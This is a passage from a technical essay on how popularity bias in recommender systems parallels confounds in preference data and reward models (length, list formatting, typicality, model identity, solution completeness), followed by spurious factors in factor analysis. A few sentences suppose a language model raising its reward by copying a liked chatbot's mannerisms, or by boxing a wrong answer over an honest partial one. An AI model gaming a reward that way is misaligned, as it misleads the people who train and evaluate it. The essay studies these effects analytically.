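where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + … is the Riemann zeta function. The bound is about 0.57 at the limiting value α = 2 and about 0.89 at α = 3, and it approaches 1 as popularity becomes more concentrated. But with α = 2, the top item would receive 1/ζ(2), or 61 percent, of all choices. The most popular film in the MovieLens data receives less than half a percent. The theorem explains why extreme concentration forces the first factor to follow popularity, but not why it does so in these datasets.

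Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power law, which real popularity counts often do not follow. One of the resulting bounds contains the term

√(1 − (N − r_max)/σ₁²)

where N is the total number of choices, r_max is the count for the most popular item and σ₁ is the largest singular value. Lin and colleagues report a σ₁² of about 560,000 for MovieLens, where N is about 995,000. The expression under the root is negative, so this bound gives no information about that dataset either.

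Another of Lyubinin's results concerns several factors at once. Let μ be the squared length of r divided by the number of users. When μ is greater than σ²ₖ₊₁, the share of r's squared length that lies in the span of the first k item vectors is at least

σ₁²(μ − σ²ₖ₊₁) / (μ(σ₁² − σ²ₖ₊₁))

Suppose σ₁² = 100, σ₂² = 40, σ₄² = 10 and μ = 60. Then the first factor must contain at least 56 percent of popularity, and the first three together at least 93 percent. Popularity may still be spread over several factors, so an analyst who sets aside the first and interprets the others as tastes could be mistaking popularity for taste.

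### Training on pairs does not avoid it

A pairwise recommender learns only which of two items a user prefers, but popularity enters its vectors as well. Write each user's vector as the average user vector p̄ plus a personal deviation dᵤ. The score becomes

pᵤ · qᵢ = p̄ · qᵢ + dᵤ · qᵢ

The term p̄ · qᵢ is the same for every user, so it works as an item offset. A model without an explicit offset can use this term to rank popular items above unpopular ones.

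Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, describe how training produces this. Each time a user chooses an item, training moves the item's vector towards the user's. A popular item's vector moves towards those of many different users, which average roughly p̄, while a niche item's vector moves towards those of the few users who like it. To find the popularity direction, they subtracted the average vector of the least popular items from that of the most popular ones. In a LightGCN model of MovieLens films, a film's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. Some correlation was guaranteed because they used popularity to construct the direction, but this did not guarantee such a close fit for films of intermediate popularity. Reward models also learn from pairs, and features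 such as length may play a role in them similar to that of popularity here.

### Why recommendations are more concentrated than choices

In the Douban data, the most popular 20 percent of items account for 86.3 percent of interactions. Lin and colleagues found that these items fill 99.7 percent of the places in matrix factorization's recommendation lists. The top 0.6 percent of items alone fill more than 63 percent of the places.

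Some of this concentration comes from ranking itself. In the table of light and heavy users above, film A is the best single guess for everybody, so an accurate recommender would put it first on every list, even though people also pick B and C. Recommenders' design and training add to the effect.

One cause is the small number of factors, which lets a model keep the strongest patterns in the table but not the weaker ones, including the tastes of small groups. When Lin and colleagues reduced the number of factors in a MovieLens model, the first singular value grew relative to the rest, and popular films made up more of the recommendations.

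Gradient training favours the strongest pattern too, because it learns that pattern first. If the k-th singular value starts at σₖ(0) and would eventually reach sₖ, its value after training time t is, in an idealised model,

σₖ(t) = sₖe^(2sₖt) / (e^(2sₖt) − 1 + sₖ/σₖ(0))

If two patterns have final strengths of 10 and 1 and both start at 0.01, the weaker will have reached only 2 percent of its final strength when the stronger has reached half of its own. Developers who stop training early, to save computing time or avoid overfitting, therefore get a model that gives popularity too much weight.

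Regularization also tends to favor popular items. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) analyses a linear recommender whose penalty multiplies each component by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the component's singular value and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 500, a component with σ² = 5,000 keeps 91 percent of its strength, and one with σ² = 50 keeps 9 percent. Components with large singular values tend to correspond to popular items.

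### People choose what they rate

Popularity would be easier to interpret if the empty cells in a ratings table were a random sample of all cells. Statisticians call data missing at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value, given what was observed. Ratings violate this condition if people avoid films they expect to dislike, or rate only the songs they love.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested the condition on Yahoo's LaunchCast, an online radio service that adapted to its listeners' ratings. They analysed 5,400 listeners who had each rated at least ten of a set of 1,000 songs in normal use. Each listener also rated ten songs picked at random from that set. High ratings were far less common among the random songs. About 1,700 of the ratings of random songs were for songs the listener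 had already rated, and the two ratings usually agreed, so the difference probably came from which songs people rated and not from a change in how they used the scale.

Comparing the two kinds of rating let Marlin and colleagues estimate how likely a listener was to have rated a song in normal use:

| Listener's opinion of the song | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
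| Chance that the listener rated it | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

Listeners were 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give a single star. If someone's true opinions were spread evenly over the five levels, their recorded ratings would average 4.4 instead of 3. In a survey, 65 percent of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

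This selection made predictions much worse. The researchers trained a model that sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes, using only ratings from normal use, and its average error on the random songs was 1.21 stars. When they added the chances in the table, which they had estimated from 400 other listeners, the error fell to 0.71. Without this correction, giving the model more groups improved its fit to the training ratings but slightly increased its error on the random songs. The extra groups reflected something about which songs people rated, and an analyst could easily have labeled them tastes.

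Items also differ greatly in how often people rate them. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) reports that each song in the Yahoo data is missing between 64 and 99.6 percent of its possible ratings. The most-rated song has about 84 times as many ratings as the least-rated one.

### Three remedies and their limits

One remedy is to give popularity its own place in the model. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, studies recommenders that predict a probability for every item in the catalogue. The ideal score for item i and user u, apart from a constant for each user, is

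ln p(i|u) = ln(p(i|u)/p(i)) + ln p(i)

The first term on the right compares this user's interest in the item with everyone's, and the last measures the item's overall popularity. If an item makes up 1 percent of all views but 4 percent of this user's, the two terms are 1.39 and −4.61, respectively. If ln p(i) is supplied as a fixed offset, the vectors need to represent only the comparison.

In simulated data, the first principal component of the item vectors had a correlation of 0.99 with log popularity when the model had no offset and 0.09 when it had one, although both models fitted the data about equally well. Cheng then trained both versions on Alibaba shopping records covering 1,413 users and 20,000 items. The offset removed 98.6 percent of the part of the scores that varied with popularity in the same way for all users. None of 2,000 random shuffles of the popularity figures among the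 items produced a comparable drop.

However, that part made up only 1.9 percent of the variation in scores even without the offset, and the leading component had a cosine of 0.53 with log popularity, far below the 0.98 that Lin and colleagues found. Cheng first subtracted each user's average score, used the logarithm of popularity, and worked with a sample in which the most popular 1 percent of items had only 5 percent of the views. How much the strongest factor reflects popularity therefore depends on the data and on how the analyst prepares the table.

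The offset must also be fixed or kept close to log popularity by a penalty. If training can adjust it freely, popularity can shift between the offset and p̄ · qᵢ without changing any prediction, which is the same kind of ambiguity as rotation. An analyst who finds an offset in a model therefore can't assume that the model's vectors are free of popularity.

Reweighting by exposure keeps the model the same but weights each rating by one divided by the chance of observing it. With the Yahoo figures, a one-star rating would count 71 times and a five-star rating 4.4 times, which on average restores the true mix of opinions. But these chances have to be estimated. When Marlin and colleagues had their model learn them along with the tastes, it tended to attribute almost all the missing ratings to two-star opinions, and most of the improvement disappeared. A few ratings with huge weights can also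 dominate training. Cheng recommends capping the weights for rare items, which limits this problem but leaves some of the bias. Reweighting also can't help with items that nobody had a chance to see.

Lin and colleagues propose a spectral penalty, which adds βσ₁² to the training loss to shrink the strongest component of the scores. On a Douban test set in which all items appeared equally often, it raised ranking accuracy from 0.0116 to 0.0186 on a scale from 0 to 1. That test favours any method that recommends popular items less often. On Yahoo's randomly chosen songs, a fairer test, accuracy rose only from 0.667 to 0.679. The penalty shrinks the strongest component whatever it contains, and it does not reduce any popularity that has spread into other factors.

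### When popularity is worth keeping

As β increased, accuracy first rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues explain that popularity carries information about an item's appeal or quality, so a recommender should stop exaggerating popularity but not eliminate it. Cheng likewise describes popularity as a mixture of exposure, availability, repeated use and real preference. In the Alibaba test, the version with the offset predicted new views slightly worse, even though it used the offset when predicting.

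Play counts alone cannot separate how much people like a song from how many people heard it. Suppose 1,000 people hear one song and 30 percent of them play it again, while 300 people hear another and all of them play it again. Both songs have 300 repeat plays, so removing popularity would treat them alike, although listeners clearly prefer the second. Random exposure, as in the Yahoo study, can reveal this preference because it gives both songs the same chance of being heard.

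For some purposes, broad appeal is the very thing the designers want to measure. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a recommender's formula in this way. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict the rating that user u gives note n as

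μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The factors fᵤ and fₙ are single numbers that represent viewpoint. The offset iₙ represents how helpful people find the note beyond what viewpoint explains. X shows a note to everyone if iₙ is at least 0.40, so it uses the shared part of the prediction without the personalised part.

The penalty on the offsets is 0.15, five times the penalty on the factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. Suppose raters with fᵤ = 1 score a note 0.5 above the level expected from their usual leniency, and nobody else has rated it. Any iₙ and fₙ that add up to 0.5 fit these ratings, and the combination with the smallest total penalty is iₙ = 0.08 and fₙ = 0.42. If raters with fᵤ = −1 also score it 0.5 above that level, the only values that fit are iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. The penalties therefore determine the split unless raters from both sides have rated the note.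 *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and threshold for the system's core model.

Twitter users surveyed in December 2021 rated notes chosen by this kind of model more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Twitter used the same survey to select the algorithm, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

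How well a model separates appeal from viewpoint depends on how well it represents viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to X's public data, with up to 212.9 million ratings. On a smaller, more recent release of the data, adding a second viewpoint factor reduced the typical error on new ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, and adding a third reduced it only to 0.289. They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and Ukraine had the most extreme average positions on the second factor. To check whether that factor reflected more than the notes' topics, they learned raters' positions without any notes on those two subjects. The positions still predicted how people rated notes about Covid and Ukraine, but the factor that predicted those ratings was only weakly related to the one they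 had named institutional trust.

A note's position on the second factor is linked to whether X publishes it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second factor and 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. Adding the second factor to the model would not get the furthest notes published under the current rule, because their offsets are low with one factor or two. But it would show that raters at one end of the second factor find these notes helpful, whereas the one-factor model makes them look like notes that few people find helpful.

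The offset also depends on who rates. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that contributors tend to rate notes written from the opposing political side, so these ratings are not missing at random either. In the 2022 version, a rater's votes counted in the final fit only if at least 66 percent of their early ratings matched the labels from a provisional fit. This rule and another about the notes that raters had written themselves removed about half of the raters. The final fit therefore left out people who often disagreed with the consensus. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how consistent they are instead of how often they agree with the majority.

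## What plays the part of popularity in a reward model?

In a recommender's table, every film has a column total, and the strongest factor can follow those totals closely. A preference dataset has no comparable count for a reward model to pick up, because a response usually appears in only one comparison. But popularity causes trouble because the ratings cover only a selection of items, and preference data is selective too. LaunchCast's listeners mostly rated songs they liked, so what a recommender could learn from them depended on which songs they chose to rate. Similarly, what a reward model can learn depends on which differences people get to judge, and whoever generates the responses decides that.

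Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, make this explicit by writing the probability of one record as a product. For a prompt x and responses A and B, it is

Pr(x) · Pr(A, B | x) · Pr(choice | x, A, B)

People usually write the prompts and make the choices, but the middle term, the chance of getting these two responses, depends on the language models and settings the developers picked. A reward model trained on the records reflects all three terms.

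### Measurable and expressed preferences

A measurable preference is a feature on which the compared responses differ, such as whether they reflect secular or traditional values. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people chose. Movva and colleagues found 22 features they could describe reliably in data from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Only 7 of those features predicted people's choices.

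They use an embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a vector, then subtract one vector from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about 4 are active for a typical pair. A feature's activation is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if B does. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset.

In the second step, GPT-5 looks at five pairs with high activations and describes how the responses differ, making five attempts per entry. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better. The correlation between these marks and the activations is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the best description if its correlation is statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 entries passed, compared with about 5 of 32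 principal components. The test is lenient, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, so most descriptions capture only part of what activates an entry.

People's choices enter only in the third step, a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's activation, measured in standard deviations, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses. An increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β. Movva and colleagues also convert the effect into a change in win rate, comparing pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B has more, at the same difference in length.

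To check how well the features explain people's choices, they predicted the choices from all the activations together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a pair in which A won gets a higher predicted probability of A winning than a pair in which B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 |
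| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 |

The Reddit data compare comments by their upvotes, and HH-RLHF is an early collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. On LMArena, a short list of features achieves 93 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so it accounts for nearly everything the reward model can predict. On HH-RLHF, the features achieve only 30 percent, so the list is missing most of what the reward model uses there. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, before calculating these figures.

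Some annotators for Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. A third of the explanations would therefore have seemed to confirm an unrelated list. The judge also ignored direction, so an annotator who praised a response's discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test therefore supports the choice of topics more than the direction of their effects.

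It is less certain whether another team would find the same features. Movva and colleagues repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different random seed and with another embedding model, and they show examples of closely matching descriptions. But Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova had difficulty reproducing the published features for PRISM and Community Alignment in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). They tried several embedding models and settings, and many of their entries overlapped so much that the descriptions were nearly identical.

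### How sampling changes what the data can measure

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew responses from 21 language models at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random. Community Alignment used a single model and asked it for four responses with diverse values.

Movva and colleagues found different features in the two datasets. PRISM's responses differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. One might give information about abortion while the other declines to discuss it. In Community Alignment, the style is more consistent and the responses differ in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or thrift, or bring up social justice. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment on sampling. But the annotators' choices can't explain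 the contrast, because the autoencoders never used them.

A reward model trained on PRISM might therefore respond strongly to refusals and hardly at all to sustainability, even if its annotators cared equally about both. An auditor who ranked the two features by their effect on the score would partly be ranking them by how often the 21 models differed on them.

Sampling can also affect the sign of a preference. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75 percent of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people rejected these responses because the request for diverse values had put sustainability into answers where it was irrelevant. A user who wanted outfits for a formal event got a response about renting clothes and thrift shops, and a beginner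 who wanted to build a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. A reward model could learn a general penalty for mentioning sustainability and apply it even when someone asks how to cut their household's emissions.

The table shows some of the largest effects that Movva and colleagues measured, along with how often the feature separated the two responses.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
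|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

LMArena's visitors and HH-RLHF's annotators disagree about refusals. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one chatbot declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it, and people overwhelmingly chose the second. A reward model trained on these choices picked the safe response in 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, it picked the safe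 response in 46.2 percent, and its accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly.

### Which model wrote the response, and who judged it

The same response rarely appears twice, but each of PRISM's 21 language models produced many responses. A reward model that could recognise their styles could learn a win rate for each model, much as a recommender learns the popularity of each item.

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind by measuring memorisation. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of 5. The memorisation of a pair is

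average Pr(correct ranking | trained on the pair) − average Pr(correct ranking | not trained on it)

A pair that the models rank correctly with probability 0.9 after training on it, and 0.4 otherwise, scores 0.5. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these quantities from 84 automatically labelled features of the responses and from the datasets' own records. They used Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the separate features. The average size of the contributions for PRISM was as follows:

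| Group of features | Pairs in the training data | Unseen pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The reward models never saw the names of the language models, so they must have picked up differences in how the language models write. When a usually unpopular language model had written the better response, the reward models tended to rank the pair wrongly if they hadn't seen it in training. They got such pairs right mainly by memorising them.

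Model identity does, however, partly reflect the quality of the answers. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models agreed closely with the users' ranking (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.81 and 0.85), and some models did write answers that people liked better. Like a film's popularity, a model's average rating is informative but a poor substitute for judging the individual item. If a language model in training adopts the mannerisms of a well-liked chatbot, its score may rise without any improvement in its answers.

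Community Alignment's responses all come from one model, so reward models trained on it can't use this shortcut. Instead, memorisation was high for users with at most a secondary education, who make up about 14 percent of the sample. Nearly all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment that sought out less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference in these users' English or their topics, and conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of how the dataset was assembled. The results are also consistent with these users having different tastes, which reward models fitted mostly to other people could reproduce only by memorising them. If so, the feature marks a real preference of a minority, and removing it would leave those users worse off.

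Length and complexity show the opposite pattern, mattering more for unseen pairs than for pairs in the training data. The reward models usually favoured the longer response, so they had to memorise the cases where people had preferred a brief one, sometimes a single word. In reinforcement learning every response is new, so the models fall back on their general preference for length, and the memorised exceptions don't help.

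Verhoeven and colleagues probably overstate how much an ordinary reward model memorises, because they trained for three passes over the data although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. Their reward models had only one billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with three-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The Shapley values explain the small network's predictions, not the internal workings of the reward models.

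### Length, structure and style

A correlation between length and choices may come from something else that long answers have in common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate five features (length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) by rewriting responses. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites. Both bear the marks of GPT-4o's editing, so they should differ mainly in the feature.

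For each feature they made 100 such pairs, collected three human judgments per pair, and took the majority. They scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They summarised the results with two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority.

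Miscalibration was above 50 percent for vagueness and jargon but only about 15 percent for structure, and it averaged 39.4 percent over all five features. In a preliminary check on 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured response 65.5 percent of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models had therefore turned a slight advantage for jargon into a strong rule that people rejected when the responses differed in little else.

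Reward models can be miscalibrated even when their overall taste matches people's, because the two can still disagree about particular pairs. The models favoured structured versions 89.5 percent of the time, and people did so about as often. If a person and a model each chose the structured version at that rate, independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or 19 percent, of pairs. The observed disagreement was 15 percent, only a little lower. People and models both like structure, then, but there is little evidence here that the models recognise when people would prefer prose. For sycophancy, too, the models' skew was similar to people's, yet models and people disagreed on about 40 percent of pairs.

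The rewriting also determines what "length" means. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened responses with redundant phrases, so their test measures a preference for padding. The models chose the padded version 60.1 percent of the time. Someone who dislikes padding may still want a longer answer if it contains more information, and these pairs can't measure that preference.

### Text that the base model makes likely

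The closest relative of popularity may be how typical a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar, predictable wording, in line with psychological findings that familiar things seem more pleasant and more truthful. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α ln π₀(y|x)

plus a noise term that depends on the prompt. Here u is how useful the response really is, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a base model, one trained only to predict text. The last term has the same form as ln p(i), the log popularity that Cheng supplied to a recommender as a fixed offset. A response that nobody has seen before has no count, but it does have a probability.

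To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They tested whether the response with the higher probability per token also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the largest Llama base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the largest GLM base model. But equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a clearly organised one may be both more probable and more helpful. In that case, part of α reflects clarity.

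Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of training, in which probabilities are proportional to π₀ · exp(βr), gives

π₀(y|x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β u(x, y))

If αβ is 0.5 and two jokes are equally good, one that was 10 times as likely as the other before training becomes about 32 times as likely. The researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse, and illustrate it with a chatbot that tells the same joke about coffee five times. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they are for the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Lost variety on its own is also not good evidence of typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

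A base model can influence the score even if annotators have no taste for typical text, because the reward model starts from its weights. Christian and colleagues traced the difference in values between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models back to this source, since the language models' word probabilities already showed it before any reward training. To compare two language models directly, the researchers treated one as if training on a reward had produced it from the other. Solving the same formula for the reward gives

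r(x, y) = (1/β) ln(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Words that neither model would ever use can have extreme ratios, so Christian and colleagues dropped the constants and weighted each ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction from Gemma to Llama in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

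Typical wording and inherited values both raise the scores of text to which the base model assigns high probability, but they need different remedies. If annotators prefer typical text, the preference is in the data and should appear whichever base model is used to measure it, as it did with Llama and GLM. Inherited values change with the base model, so retraining on the same comparisons from a different base model can help tell the two causes apart.

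Even a very large preference dataset may not remove inherited values. The gap between Llama and Gemma was still striking in two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

### Complete solutions

Rewards that don't come from human comparisons can have similar problems. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from reinforcement learning. Some of its entries separated the two groups cleanly and could easily have been mistaken for features of good reasoning.

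The researchers then tried to separate the high-reward texts from the low-reward ones without using hidden states. A classifier that used only words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. Using only three features of the format gave an AUC of 0.70: the length, whether the reasoning section had a closing tag, and whether the text contained a boxed final answer. Length alone gave 0.60. Of the high-reward texts, 99 percent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones. Much of the difference between the groups was whether the model had finished the problem.

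The 0.70 figure is imprecise (± 0.20), and the results come from single runs. Finishing is part of solving a problem, so completeness is a legitimate reason for a higher reward. It becomes a confound when an analyst mistakes it for sound reasoning, or when a language model learns that a boxed wrong answer scores higher than an honest partial one.

### Confound or preference?

A feature such as length or a list is a confound if it predicts people's choices only because it accompanies something else, and a preference if people would still choose it with everything else equal. The rewritten pairs come closest to testing this. Structure seems to be largely a preference, because people chose structured responses more consistently in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, where other differences obscured the effect. Jargon looks like a confound, perhaps because technical terms tend to appear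 in knowledgeable answers.

Treating a real preference as a confound and correcting for it can make a reward model disagree with people more often. Correcting a recommender for popularity carries the same risk. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to disfavour added structure, disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The same treatment reduced disagreement over vagueness by 22.8 percentage points, so whether it helps depends on the feature.

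The preference for lists is also only an average. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between Community Alignment's annotators. The feature for prose instead of lists had an average coefficient of −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, by far the widest spread of any feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer prose. For these people, a reward for lists is an error, even though it reflects the majority's real preference. The same person may also want a list for a recipe and prose for a letter of condolence, which a single coefficient can't represent either.

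A feature can reflect a real preference that developers still should not reward. LMArena's visitors apparently want chatbots to fulfil toxic requests, since Movva and colleagues found signs of the same preference in pairs without an explicit refusal. Better statistics would only confirm that preference. Developers deciding whether to train on it are deciding whose wishes count, much as Community Notes did when it chose to publish notes that people with opposing viewpoints both find helpful.

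### What controlling for length can settle

The regression by Movva and colleagues holds the difference in word count constant, so if a feature still predicts choices, length alone is unlikely to be the reason. The 19-point advantage of headings, lists and bold type on LMArena is therefore not just a reward for longer answers. Without this control, features that only reflect length appear among the expressed preferences.

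The control can't show whether people like length itself. Suppose annotators care only about useful facts, each fact adds 0.5 to an answer's log odds of winning, and each takes 20 words. Then 0.5 per fact and 0.025 per word predict every choice equally well, and so does any weighted average of the two. Real answers contain varying amounts of padding, so facts and words are not perfectly correlated. But with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. If nobody has counted the facts, their effect shows up in the coefficient on length.

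Holding length constant also changes what a coefficient measures. If two answers are equally long and only one has a disclaimer, that one must have less of something else. A negative coefficient may then mean that people dislike disclaimers, or that they miss the content the disclaimer replaced. The same ambiguity affects sustainability in Community Alignment, where each sentence about renewable energy replaced practical advice.

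Word count is also a crude control. The regression assigns a 200-word difference the same effect whether the answers are 100 and 300 words long or 900 and 1,100. Features related to length can still affect the win rate after the correction, even in opposite directions. In the Reddit data, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote then raises the win rate by 29 points, while one described as detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations lowers it by 10. The two descriptions can't both be accurate accounts of what Reddit users think of detail.

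Varying length and content separately would give a clearer answer. Annotators could compare short and long versions of a response that contain the same facts, and versions of equal length that contain few or many facts. Like the randomly chosen songs in the Yahoo study, these pairs would isolate a preference that is mixed with others in ordinary use. A reward model's scores on the same pairs would show whether it rewards length or the number of facts.

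## Can convincing factors appear where there is no such structure?

The length of a response and the popularity of a film are real properties, even when analysts mistake them for tastes. A spurious factor comes from noise, sampling or the method of analysis, and does not correspond to anything people prefer. It can still explain much of the variance and be easy to name, so neither of these is good evidence that a factor is real.

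### Noise

Factor analysts often begin by computing the eigenvalues of their variables' correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, measured in units of one variable's variance, so with 100 variables the eigenvalues add up to 100. If the variables are unrelated and the sample is unlimited, every eigenvalue is exactly 1. This suggests the simple rule of keeping only components with eigenvalues above 1, which is usually credited to Kaiser, the inventor of varimax.

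In a finite sample, unrelated variables correlate slightly by chance, and the leading components collect these correlations. For J unrelated variables measured on n cases, Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, give the range in which the eigenvalues should fall:

(1 − √(J/n))² to (1 + √(J/n))²

With 100 variables and 1,000 cases, the formula gives a range of 0.47 to 1.73 for the eigenvalues. The theory behind it also implies that about 47 of the 100 eigenvalues exceed 1, and that their components account for about 60 percent of the variance. An analyst who followed Kaiser's rule would report 47 factors in data that have none. Even with 25 cases per variable, the eigenvalues range from 0.64 to 1.44. The rule is nonetheless the default in widely used statistical software, including SPSS and SAS.

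The standard remedy is parallel analysis, which Horn (1965) introduced in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*. The analyst generates many tables of unrelated random variables, each the same size as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares each real eigenvalue with the random eigenvalues of the same rank. In the version most often recommended, the analyst goes through the factors from the largest eigenvalue down and keeps those that come before the first one that fails to exceed 95 percent of its random counterparts. This is an early example of a null comparison, which runs the same analysis on material that can't contain the structure of interest.

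Parallel analysis can also reject real factors that are too weak to detect in a given sample. Suppose a questionnaire has eight questions, four for each of two traits. The traits correlate at 0.6, and each question loads at 0.4 on its trait. With unlimited data, the first two eigenvalues would be 1.86 and 1.10, because the first factor captures most of what the traits have in common. In Braeken and van Assen's simulated samples of 100 people, the second eigenvalue averaged 1.26. Eight unrelated questions can easily produce one that large, so the analyst would probably miss the second trait.

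### Trends

Parallel analysis uses random tables with independent rows, but in many real tables the rows are dependent, as in a table of economic statistics with a row for each quarter. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, studied series that drift independently of one another. In the basic case each series is a random walk, whose next value is its current value plus a random step. Although the series have nothing in common, a few principal components account for nearly all of their variation, and the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also give a small number.

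This happens because the steps of a random walk accumulate, so most of its variation consists of slow rises and falls. The principal components are slow waves, and a few of them added in the right proportions approximate almost any slow curve. The first is half a cosine wave, which falls from the start of the period to the end. Series that happened to fall get a positive weight on it, and those that happened to rise get a negative one. The second is a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle.

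Onatski and Wang (2024) explain in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* that the variances of the waves are proportional to 1/π², 1/(2π)², 1/(3π)² and so on. These numbers add up to 1/6, so the first three waves account for 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variation. Three factors therefore seem to explain 83 percent of the variation in a large collection of unrelated random walks.

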